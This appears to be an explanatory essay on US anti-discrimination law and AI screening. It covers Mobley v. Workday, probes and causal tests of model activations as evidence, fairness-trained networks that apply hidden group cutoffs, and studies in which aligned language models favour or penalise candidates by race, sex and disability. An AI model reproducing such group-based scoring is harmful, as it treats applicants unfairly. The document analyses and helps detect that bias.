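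Recognising race may even help a model avoid bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words. The aligned 70-billion-parameter model paired "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the version without alignment training. Smaller aligned models tended to represent the two words as colours rather than races. When the researchers replaced these representations with ones from an explicitly racial context, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

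Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race activates the model's safeguards. But their edit may instead have turned a question about colours into one about people, and pairing words is very different from approving mortgages. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found that erasing race from models' internal representations reduced bias in hiring decisions. Even so, a lender can't assume that a model that encodes less about race will be fairer. If Gemma's equal treatment depends partly on recognising racially associated names, removing that ability could make its decisions less fair.

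### Past decisions and future risk

Separating liability for a past decision from supervision of future risk makes the two interpretations easier to reconcile. A lender can be liable only if it treated someone worse. Regulation B, the US fair-lending rule, defines discriminating against an applicant as treating that applicant less favourably than others.

In 1,478 of the 1,500 mortgage pairs, the name made no difference to the decision. Gemma approved 12 of the other files only under a white name and ten only under a Black name. If the 12 belonged to real Black applicants, each could point to an otherwise identical file with a better result, even though the group averages were almost equal. The ten opposite results suggest that the model may have been unstable near the cut-off. Either way, the paired decisions would be the applicants' best evidence, and showing that a fortyfold push reverses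 other people's approvals would add little.

US law on misleading credit files offers a partial analogy. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned 8,185 people whose credit files contained misleading alerts that they might be on a government sanctions list. The Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the credit bureau's failure to use reasonable procedures, but the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company, could not. The Court compared these internal files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer (Troutman Pepper, 2021).

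The U.S. Supreme Court also said that a risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent that harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. It was persuaded by the argument that risk alone can't justify damages. The case concerned who may sue in federal court, not what counts as discrimination. But if a model encoded an applicant's race and would have rejected the applicant under any name, that person is in much the same position as the people whose files never left the company.

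Supervisors can act before anyone has been hurt. Agarwal and colleagues note that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy home loans from US lenders, issued rules in December 2025 and April 2026 that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Given results like Gemma's, a supervisor could reasonably ask a lender to retest its decisions whenever it changes the prompt, the model or the information in the files, and before it passes activations to another program. Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators also require tests of the model's internals.

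A reversal at 40 times the natural difference gives a supervisor reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how likely harm is. If the lender's own planned prompt produces a racial gap on realistic files, the risk is much more concrete, and a court would have better grounds to consider it imminent.

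## Does a model's inference prove disparate treatment under US law?

In July 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco accepted that screening software could plausibly have inferred Derek Mobley's race and age from his job applications, but in the same ruling she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Internal detection can help a claimant like Mobley show that a system had information about his protected attributes. To prove disparate treatment, he also has to show that an attribute was a reason for the rejection, and that someone responsible for the decision intended this. A probe that detects an attribute inside the model is weak evidence that it was a reason for the rejection, and almost no evidence of intent.

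### What Mobley had to show

Mobley graduated from Morehouse in 1995 and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screen applicants through Workday and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for disparate treatment and disparate impact.

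Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the elements of disparate treatment in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The claimant must belong to a protected group, be qualified for the job and have suffered a harmful decision. Either comparable people outside the group must also have fared better, or something else about the decision must suggest discrimination. Workday argued that Mobley had not disclosed his race or age, and that nothing suggested the company intended to discriminate. The table shows what tests of a model's internals could contribute on each point.

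| Point in dispute | What internal tests could add |
|---|---|
| Membership of a protected group | Nothing, since the applicant can testify to it |
| Qualifications | Little, though erasure might show that he would have passed without a race penalty |
| A harmful decision | Nothing, unless records show that the model scored his application |
| Better treatment of others, or other signs of discrimination | A causal test could be strong evidence; a probe adds very little |
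| Disclosure of race or age | A probe could show that the model encoded it |
| Intent | A causal test could support an inference, but only with evidence about people |

Judge Lin sided with Mobley on disclosure. He had alleged that screening software can infer race and age from details such as an applicant's college, and he had given Workday's platform his Morehouse degree, his graduation year and a long work history. She therefore considered it plausible that the tools could detect that he was African American and over forty. At this stage of a case a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so she accepted for the time being that the software might have encoded his race and age, without finding that it had. A successful probe of Workday's models could replace that assumption with evidence, which would help this part of his claim more than any other.

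### Awareness of effects is not intent

Mobley argued that Workday intended to discriminate because it knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Judge Lin replied that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, requires more than awareness that a policy will hurt a protected group. She dismissed the intent claims, but said Mobley could ask to restore them if discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, revealed discriminatory intent.

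The best-known statement of this rule comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney repeatedly ranked below male veterans with lower exam scores. The legislature must have known that the preference would exclude many women, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. Swisher explains in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the decision-maker must have chosen the policy at least partly "because of" its harmful effect, and not merely "in spite of" it, so foreseeing the effect is not enough. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but the Ninth Circuit applies a similar rule to employment statutes.

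One of the earlier model screeners scored applicants only on experience, and it interviewed 69% of men and 31% of women. A probe could predict an applicant's sex from the screener's single activation. Suppose the employer learns of the gap and keeps the screener because the job requires experience. The employer has then acted in spite of the effect on women, so a claimant would have to argue disparate impact rather than disparate treatment. Showing the employer the probe result would not change this, because the result only reflects the men's greater experience.

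Intent does not require hostility, however. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although this generalisation was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on employment discrimination, without requiring proof that the department disliked women. The department had treated each woman according to her sex. So if an employer deliberately scores women lower because women in its records left their jobs sooner, it can't defend itself by proving that the prediction is accurate.

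Massachusetts sorted people by military service, while the Los Angeles department sorted them by sex. Anyone could read these criteria in the statute or the pension rules. A neural network has no such text, so evidence from inside the model could matter most for identifying its criterion, by helping to show whether it penalises women because of their sex or because they have less experience.

### Age, or something that goes with age?

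Judge Lin also cited *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which the Supreme Court distinguished age from traits that correlate with it. The company had fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before his ten years of service would have entitled him to a pension. Older workers tend to have longer service, but a worker under 40 can also have ten years. The Court therefore held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not, by itself, age discrimination. It left open whether an employer discriminates by age if it targets people near their pensions because it assumes they are old.

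Mobley's graduation year raises the same question. A screener might give an applicant with a 1995 degree a lower score because his technical training is less recent, or because the date indicates that he is over forty. A probe would detect age in both cases.

A causal test could help to separate age from recency of training. Suppose changing the year of an applicant's degree from 1995 to 2015 raises the score by 3 points. The year matters, but that result doesn't explain why. An expert could then follow the Court's method and consider older people with recent training. She writes pairs of résumés with the same recent degree, one for a 30-year-old and one for a 55-year-old who studied late. She then computes the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two groups, and neutralises it. If the penalty for a 1995 degree shrinks from 3 points to 0.5, while random edits of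 the same size leave it near 3, most of the penalty depends on information that the model also uses to represent age. The employer would have trouble attributing that to a preference for recent training. If the penalty stays at 3, the employer's explanation becomes more plausible, though the model may also represent the applicant's age elsewhere.

Even with the first result, the expert would have shown only what affected the model. The plaintiff would still have to show that the same factor motivated the employer, which was the issue in *Hazen Paper*.

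### Motive without knowledge

In 2015 the Supreme Court distinguished an employer's knowledge from its motive in a case against the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch. Samantha Elauf had worn a headscarf to an interview there, and the company's dress code banned caps. The interviewer guessed that she wore it for religious reasons but never asked, and a manager told the interviewer not to hire her. The company argued that it could not have discriminated because it had no actual knowledge that she needed a religious exception.

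The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores* that an employer that turns away an applicant to avoid making a religious exception can violate the ban on religious discrimination even if it only suspects that she will need one. The Court added that an employer that knows about the need does not violate the ban if avoiding the exception is not its motive.

Both halves of that ruling are relevant to hidden inference. An employer that acts on a guess about an applicant's race can't defend itself by saying that he never disclosed it. The race probe in an earlier example gave one applicant an 88% probability of being Black, and a recruiter who rejected him on that suspicion would be liable even though she might have been wrong. But an employer can lawfully reject an applicant for another reason while aware of his race, as interviewers often are when they meet applicants in person.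 A probe is at best evidence of something like awareness, which a claimant does not strictly need to show and which would not be enough to prove disparate treatment.

*Abercrombie* is less useful for deciding whose motive matters. A manager made the decision in that case and could explain it in court, so the Court had no reason to consider a decision that no person had made.

### Changing one thing at a time

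The nearest legal equivalent of a matched-pair test comes from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Supreme Court held that firing people for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made the difference. The Court described the method as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing is a "but-for" cause. A decision can have several such causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another one.

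For example, the biased screener from the last two sections scores each applicant at 2 × experience − 1 × race, where race is 1 for the Black systems administrator and −1 for a white applicant. The employer interviews anyone who scores at least 6. The table compares the two men at three levels of experience.

| Experience activation | Administrator | White applicant | Is race a but-for cause of the administrator's result? |
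|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, rejected | 5, rejected | No |
| 3 | 5, rejected | 7, interviewed | Yes |
| 4 | 7, interviewed | 9, interviewed | No |

Race lowers the administrator's score by one point at every level but changes the result only in the middle row. In the top row, the employer would have rejected him anyway.

Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a claimant can win by showing that race, sex, religion or national origin was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or order the employer to hire the claimant. The Supreme Court has held that this lower standard doesn't apply to the federal age-discrimination statute (*Gross v. FBL Financial Services*,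 2009) or to section 1981, an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts (*Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*, 2020). Mobley sued under all three statutes. A test showing that race and age each lowered his score without changing the result might have proved causation in his Title VII race claim, but not in his age claim.

A matched-pair test that records only interviews and rejections would miss the case in the top row. A test that records scores would find it without access to the model's activations. Internal tests are more useful if the system reveals no score, or if the parties dispute what the changed words signal. The *Bostock* test depends on changing one thing at a time, but changing an applicant's college changes more than the racial signal. Erasing a race direction, as Karvonen and Marks did, is one way to narrow down what caused the difference.

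Proving causation under *Bostock* does not by itself prove intent. The employers in that case had deliberately acted on what they knew about their workers. The Court also imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law even if it carefully avoids finding out which applicants are Black, because it intentionally made hiring depend on race or religion. But that employer wrote the rule itself, so the example does not address a rule that nobody wrote, which a model may learn in training.

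### Whose intent counts?

Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a related example, in which a vendor deliberately supplies a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know this. The lawyer conceded that an applicant could not sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. The judge wrote that if the law exempted the vendor too, it seemed that no party would be liable. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet program, however, is not an agent of an employer that uses the program to filter out everyone over forty.

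The vendor in her example knows what its tool does, but a tool could also learn from past hiring decisions to mark down graduates of those colleges without anyone knowing. If a human recruiter marked them down because they were Black, the employer would ordinarily be liable for the recruiter's decisions, even if its directors were unaware of them.

Judge Lin refused to draw what she called an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers when she considered whether Mobley could sue Workday. On intent, though, she looked for facts about the company and did not ask whether the software had rejected Mobley for a racial reason. She found that Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Swisher sums up the dismissal with the remark that an algorithm has no intent, which the judge did not rule on.

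A court could instead attribute a model's reasons to the company that uses it, as it would attribute a recruiter's. A sound causal test would then nearly prove disparate treatment. But the precedents define intent in terms of human purposes and beliefs, and a test of activations shows only which information changes the output. Attributing the model's reasons to the company would also make it liable for disparate treatment that it had made every reasonable effort to prevent. Congress could adopt that rule, but *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper* don't establish it.

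If the case depends on the developer's intent, the best evidence will be instructions, emails and choices of training data. Tests of the model's internals can help lawyers find that evidence. If a penalty for historically Black colleges is missing from one version of a screener and present in the next, the lawyers know which change to investigate and whom to question. Proof that an engineer added the penalty on purpose would be much stronger evidence of intent than the penalty itself.

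The hardest case is an employer that learns what its tool does and keeps using it, and the answer depends on what the employer learned. If an auditor reports only that a probe can predict race from the model's activations, the same is true of many harmless models. If the auditor reports that Black applicants get fewer interviews, the employer knows of an adverse effect, but *Feeney* and the Ninth Circuit treat that knowledge alone as insufficient to prove discriminatory intent.

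Suppose instead that the auditor submits the employer's own files twice, with and without a racial signal, and finds that the signal lowers scores. Neutralising race inside the model removes the penalty, but random edits of the same size do not. The employer reads the report and renews its contract for the tool. It now knows that race itself is lowering scores, whereas Massachusetts knew only that a neutral preference would favour men. A claimant could argue that the employer has adopted a racial criterion, just as the Los Angeles pension managers adopted one based on sex, and that its satisfaction with the tool's accuracy is no defence.

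This argument is strong, but Judge Lin did not have to consider it, because Mobley had alleged only awareness of effects. The employer's best reply would be that the auditor's race direction also captured the prestige of the applicant's college or the applicant's social class. If so, the employer knew only that the model used a factor correlated with race, and *Hazen Paper* would support its defense. The quality of the causal test would then affect the proof of both intent and cause.

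The argument also gives companies a reason not to test their models. An employer can't be accused of ignoring an audit it never commissioned, and if it does commission one, it may have to decide whether it can lawfully take race into account to fix the model.

### Do algorithms escape the doctrine?

Many scholars think that disparate treatment doctrine can't deal with learned models at all. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that the intent standard becomes unworkable, and perhaps incoherent, when courts apply it to AI. Its example is a lender whose model never receives race but learns that people who shop at certain stores or live in certain districts default more often. Those facts predict default partly because of segregation and unequal wealth. The model reproduces a racial disparity even though no one at the lender has considered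 race.

They also doubt that courts would treat a model's internal reconstruction of race as a racial classification, which the Constitution allows only with an especially strong justification. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), where a prosecutor had removed Spanish-speaking Latino jurors because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Supreme Court accepted this reason as race-neutral. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that a decision made for a reason closely correlated with race does not violate equal protection unless it is based on race itself.

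This argument depends partly on AI systems being too opaque to explain, and causal tests weaken that part. If an expert can show that a screener lowers scores through a representation of race, and that the colleges and neighbourhoods have no effect once she neutralises that representation, the claimant has more than a correlation. *Hernandez* also involved a person who offered another reason, and the Court believed him. But a better explanation of the model doesn't show what anyone at the company wanted, so Banks and colleagues remain largely right about human intent.

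Swisher goes further and proposes a new legal test because he thinks the existing ones fail. He would ask how much a system's categories reveal about group membership and whether they lead to harm, rather than whether the system "used" a protected characteristic. Under current law, the distinction between encoding a characteristic and using it still matters.

Other scholars read the doctrine more broadly. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, builds on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which repeated an old principle that what the law forbids directly "cannot be done indirectly". A college that penalised a combination of test scores and volunteering in order to admit fewer East Asian students would break the law, even though neither factor refers to race. Fagan treats deliberate use of a proxy as unlawful, just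 like open use of the attribute, but innocent use of the same variable may be lawful.

Even a perfect statistical substitute for a trait leaves open the question of intent. In Fagan's example, a bank predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, these two facts lose all their predictive power, because they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan thinks the bank may still consider them, provided it doesn't intend to deny loans to divorced people and the practice has no unlawful disparate impact.

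Sometimes a proxy is so closely tied to a group, and so useless for any legitimate purpose, that a court can presume intent to discriminate. Fagan quotes the Supreme Court's example from 1993: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." A rule against graduates of historically Black colleges is similar, because attending one is weak evidence of whether someone can run a computer network. A preference for applicants who live near the office is harder to condemn, since a short commute may have some value to the employer. Even if a causal test shows that a screener penalises graduates of Morehouse, a historically Black college, a judge still has to decide whether any legitimate purpose could explain the penalty and whether a person adopted it or it arose only from training.

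*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* separates two concerns about proxies that judges often blend. Using a proxy that is functionally equivalent to race can amount to disparate racial treatment, while using one that is merely correlated with race raises a concern about unequal outcomes. Courts have treated geographic location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges and for hairstyles that people strongly associate with a racial group. An expert's measurement of how closely a model links a hairstyle to race cannot settle whether a judge will treat the two as equivalent.

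This dispute has become more urgent because the Trump administration has attacked disparate impact, the theory that most easily covers unintended discrimination. Banks and colleagues report that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions in June 2026. One concluded that federal guidance implementing Title VII's disparate-impact provisions is unconstitutional, and the other that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. The opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. If judges agreed with them, more claimants would have to prove disparate treatment, and evidence about the basis for a model's decisions would become much more valuable.

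### The Workday case since 2024

Mobley's suit has grown since the first ruling, but it is proceeding on disparate impact rather than intent, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more named claimants and claims of sex discrimination, and Judge Lin agreed.

One of the newcomers, Jill Hughes, has survived cancer and has asthma. In March 2026 the judge dismissed her disability claim because, as HR Dive (2026) reported, the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Three weeks later, the claimants amended the complaint to allege that the software could detect interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and screen people out based on their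 inferred health. Judge Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June.

The two steps in the new allegation would need separate tests. A probe might show that the model encodes poor health, but only a causal test could show whether it scores Hughes lower because of her health or because a year away from work left her with less recent experience. A penalty for the gap might still have an unlawful impact on disabled applicants, even if the model never inferred anything about illness.

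*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the June ruling also dismissed a race claim by FaithLinh Rowe, who had newly alleged disparate impact against Asian American applicants. Judge Lin dismissed it because the earlier race allegations concerned only Black applicants and Rowe had not asked for permission to add hers. The judge did not decide whether the software disadvantages Asian Americans. Mobley's race claim continued. The judge also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

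The claimants had filed a further amended complaint by 1 July, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026). A few days later, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the claimants asked to proceed as a class action.

Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that, for most of the group, there is no evidence its AI scored them. It also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the available data do not contain it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March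 2027. She has not yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

The missing opinion matters even for disparate impact, where the claimants must show that Workday's tools produced the gap between groups but need not show that the tools responded to race or age itself. Comparing employers that switched the tools on with employers that did not could provide evidence of causation. Workday says that the claimants' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because people join such a lawsuit after failing to get jobs, so their experiences can't show whether the features changed applicants' overall success rate.

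Workday's products, as the company describes them, would also complicate any internal test. The case concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, trained them on different data and let each customer configure them. If so, finding race in the activations of one feature would be little evidence about the others, and the results of a causal test under one employer's settings might not apply to another employer.

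### Can a probe rebut "we don't look at race"?

A more modest use of internal detection is to test a company's claims about its own software. Workday told Fortune (2025) that it had not trained its recruiting tools to use, "or even identify", protected attributes such as race, age and disability. In June 2026 it told HR Dive that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits.

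Such statements can mean several things, and a probe contradicts only one of them.

| What a company might claim | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The software never receives a race field | A record of the inputs that includes one |
| Nobody trained the software to identify race | Training records or testimony |
| The software cannot identify race | A successful probe on held-out applications |
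| Race does not affect the scores | A well-controlled causal test |

Workday's 2025 statement is mainly about how its models are trained. A successful probe would not prove it false, because models often learn to encode attributes they weren't trained to identify. The later statement, "looks only at qualifications", is ambiguous. A probe could refute it if it means that the models contain no information about race, but only a causal test could refute it if it means that race doesn't affect the result.

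A company might also reply that any program that reads the word "Morehouse" contains a clue to race, just as a filing cabinet does. Running the same probe on an untrained network tests this reply. If the probe works much better on the company's model, the filing-cabinet comparison fails. If it works equally well on both, the company's statement was careless, but its software may only have preserved the text.

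Evidence that contradicts the employer's explanation can still help a claimant. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may treat an employer's false explanation for a decision as evidence of discrimination. Suppose an employer testifies that it rejected the administrator purely on his qualifications, but a causal test shows that he would have passed without the race penalty. The explanation is then false, and the jury may decide why the employer gave it. If a probe shows only that the software could identify his race, the employer was wrong about what its software can do, but its explanation for the rejection may still be true. If the employer sincerely believed the vendor's assurances, its mistake is better evidence of poor diligence than of a discriminatory motive.

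## Can training a model to be fairer count as disparate treatment?

An employer that finds its screening model selects 69% of men and 31% of women for interviews might retrain it to produce more equal results. In experiments on photographs, this kind of retraining made people's sex easier to recover from a network's activations. A rule that treated internal detection as proof of discrimination would therefore count against some models because engineers had tried to make them fairer. Men who lost interviews because of the retraining might also have a discrimination claim. US law forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for men and women on hiring tests, and a network can apply different cutoffs even if its inputs don't include anyone's sex.

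### Two cutoffs without a field for sex

Engineers often use sex labels to train a model and withhold them once it is in use. Some have concluded that such a model can't treat the sexes differently. In 2018 the computer scientists Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley explained why this doesn't follow. Let x be everything in an applicant's file except sex, s the applicant's sex, and f(x, s) a rule that uses both. If the file gives sex away, so that s = g(x) for some calculation g, then:

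f(x, s) = f(x, g(x))

The right-hand side depends only on x, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn it and make the same decisions without sex as an input. In the paper's demonstration on invented data, a classifier used hair length as a stand-in for sex.

Using a stand-in for sex can put people in the wrong group. If a model adds points for long hair in order to help women, a long-haired man gets the points and a short-haired woman doesn't. Lipton and his colleagues argued that an open adjustment for each group is better than a hidden one. They also proved that the most accurate way to keep two groups' selection rates within a set distance of each other is to give each group its own cutoff. Training for equal rates might therefore push a network towards separate cutoffs, if it can tell the groups apart.

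### What fairness training did to face classifiers

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in networks that classify photographs of celebrities. The researchers chose nine yes-or-no labels, including "male", "young", "attractive" and "smiling". Each network predicted one label, and the researchers treated one of the other eight as the protected attribute, which made 72 pairs. The law does not protect many of these attributes, such as wearing glasses.

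The researchers trained the networks to minimise this total:

prediction error + λ × (average score of group 1 − average score of group 0)²

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises a gap between the groups. For each pair, the researchers tried twelve values of λ, starting at zero, and trained a linear probe on each network's last layer.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks judged attractiveness and sex was the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. It was already near 90% without fairness training, so an auditor who tested only whether sex was detectable would have found that it was in every version.

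On a second set of photographs, labeled by race, fairness training improved the probe's accuracy at telling white people from everyone else by 2.6 to 5.9 points. Results were more mixed when the researchers changed some training labels instead of adding a penalty. With that method and a smaller network, the trend was positive in 20 of 24 pairs but significantly negative in one.

In the chest X-ray study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. That study compared many training methods and counted missed diagnoses, while Lohaus and colleagues penalised differences in average scores. A network can shrink those differences by detecting the groups and adjusting for them, so a stronger encoding can accompany a smaller gap. An auditor who doesn't know a model's training method can't tell from the strength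 of an encoding which group, if any, the model favours.

### A network with two heads

To find out whether the fairness-trained networks used sex, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that openly did so and checked whether it made the same decisions. It has two outputs, or heads, which read the same last layer. One head, f(x), predicts the target, such as attractiveness. The other, g(x), predicts the protected attribute and gives a value near 0 for one group and near 1 for the other. The researchers then combine them:

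F(x) = f(x) + a1·g(x) + a2

Here a1 is the number of points a person gets for belonging to group 1, and a2 shifts everyone's score equally.

The earlier screener that scored only experience shows the effect. Men averaged four years, women averaged two, and the employer interviewed anyone with at least three. Its score can be written as f = 2 × years − 6, where a score of 0 or more earns an interview, and g is 1 for women and 0 for men. With a1 = 4 and a2 = −2, men need four years and women need two, and half of each group gets an interview.

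| Applicant | Original score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 3.5 years | 1, interviewed | −1, rejected |
| Woman, 3.5 years | 1, interviewed | 3, interviewed |
| Man, 2.5 years | −1, rejected | −3, rejected |
| Woman, 2.5 years | −1, rejected | 1, interviewed |

About 19% of the men lose an interview and 19% of the women gain one. Because both heads are weighted sums of the same activations, an engineer can add their weights into a single head. The finished network then has no field or separate output for sex.

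Lohaus and colleagues searched for values of a1 and a2 that reproduced the decisions of a fairness-trained network. On attractiveness, the reproduced decisions matched the network's about as often as two fairness-trained networks with different random starts matched each other. The researchers then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest versions, while retraining from a new random start changed only about 7%. They concluded that the fairness-trained networks were in effect applying a different cutoff to each group.

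That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers swapped sex in the two-headed copy rather than in the fairness-trained network. Swapping it in the original would have been a more direct test, because two networks can agree on most decisions for different reasons. In a second task, recognising smiles, fairness training narrowed the gap only from about 15 to 10 percentage points, and too few decisions changed to establish disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues also limit their claim to some methods and some datasets. They don't expect the same result from methods that train a network to remove the attribute from its activations, at least in the last layer.

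### Alignment training in 29 language models

Developers use alignment training to turn a language model into a chatbot, not to equalise hiring rates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, a May 2026 study, measured how this training changes hiring decisions. It tested 20 aligned models and 9 that had only learned to predict text, giving ten matched comparisons of a model before and after alignment.

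Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 US occupations. Every résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status, and the candidates' qualifications varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each fact affected the choice. The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the matched comparisons, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and increased the disability penalty by 152%.

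These increases are less striking than they sound, because the models barely responded to qualifications before alignment, and a model that chooses almost at random can't favour any group much. Alignment also raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%, so it is fairer to compare the demographic effects after dividing each by the effect of a year's work experience. In the table, positive figures are advantages and negative figures are penalties.

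| Characteristic | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male | +3.3 months of experience | +3.8 months |
| Black rather than white | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled rather than not | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Sex and race gained a little weight relative to experience, while disability lost some. The absolute effect of all three still grew, which would matter to a rejected candidate.

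The researchers also recorded the activations at each layer of some of the models just before the model answered. They changed one label on the first candidate's résumé, such as "male" to "female", and measured how far the change moved the activations along the direction that separates choosing the first candidate from choosing the second. In the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, an open model, alignment shifted the effect of being female by 0.267 towards hiring and the effect of being Black by 0.440, but it shifted the effect of being disabled by 0.083 away from hiring.

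This is a matched-pair test whose result is read from the activations, so it is better evidence that the models use the attributes than that they encode them. It doesn't show whether alignment made the groups easier to tell apart. The résumés stated the attributes, so the test also doesn't show how the models would treat attributes they had to infer.

Olmo's training data may explain the difference. Among its safety-related training conversations, 34% fewer advocated equality for disabled people than advocated gender equality, and 40% fewer than advocated racial equality. Retraining the model on more balanced data would test this explanation.

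### The ban on group cutoffs

A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. The city finds that the written exam predicts success only for white candidates and the field test only for the others. It can't lawfully weight the two parts differently by race, even if doing so would predict performance better. A federal appeals court has also said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would break this rule. Courts have, however, allowed different standards for men and women in physical tests, such as thirty push-ups for men and fourteen for women.

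Using the two-headed screener to give women four extra points would be much like adding points to exam scores. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a fairness-trained network that makes the same decisions as the two-headed one should get the same legal treatment, because courts often infer disparate treatment from systematic differences in how similar people are treated.

An employer could reply that the applicants weren't really similar. If the screener was trained on managers' ratings that undervalued women, a woman with a score of 5 might be as good as a man with a score of 7, and the adjustment would correct a faulty measurement. Lohaus and colleagues think this defence could work only in narrow circumstances. Bent's firefighter example suggests that the defence might fail altogether against the ban on group cutoffs, because the city's adjustment also corrected a faulty measurement. The ban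 covers only employment-related tests, so it doesn't apply to loans or medical triage. Whether a machine-learning model counts as such a test is a separate question for Bent.

Intent may be easier to prove here than in a case like Mobley's. A model can learn a racial penalty from old hiring decisions without anyone writing it, but a developer adds a fairness penalty deliberately, supplying race labels and choosing a value for λ. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Bent regards those choices together as an expressed intent to treat races differently, even if the model never receives race once it is in use. Lohaus and colleagues also cite the opposing view of the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his colleagues, who think courts are less likely to object to fairness measures in a model's initial design than to later changes to individual scores.

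In the ten matched comparisons of language models, alignment made the models favour women more. This doesn't provide similar evidence of intent, because a developer who trained a chatbot to avoid offensive answers may never have considered hiring.

### Ricci, Harvard and Ames

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a decision by New Haven, Connecticut, to discard the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. The city did so because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the race of the successful candidates. An employer could justify such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider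 how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Retraining a model could fall on either side of that line. An employer that compares several screeners before anyone applies is designing a test. An employer that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the racial balance of the results and rescores the same applicants with a retrained model is much closer to what New Haven did. Companies update models repeatedly, so the same retraining can be both a correction to the last round of hiring and a design choice for the next.

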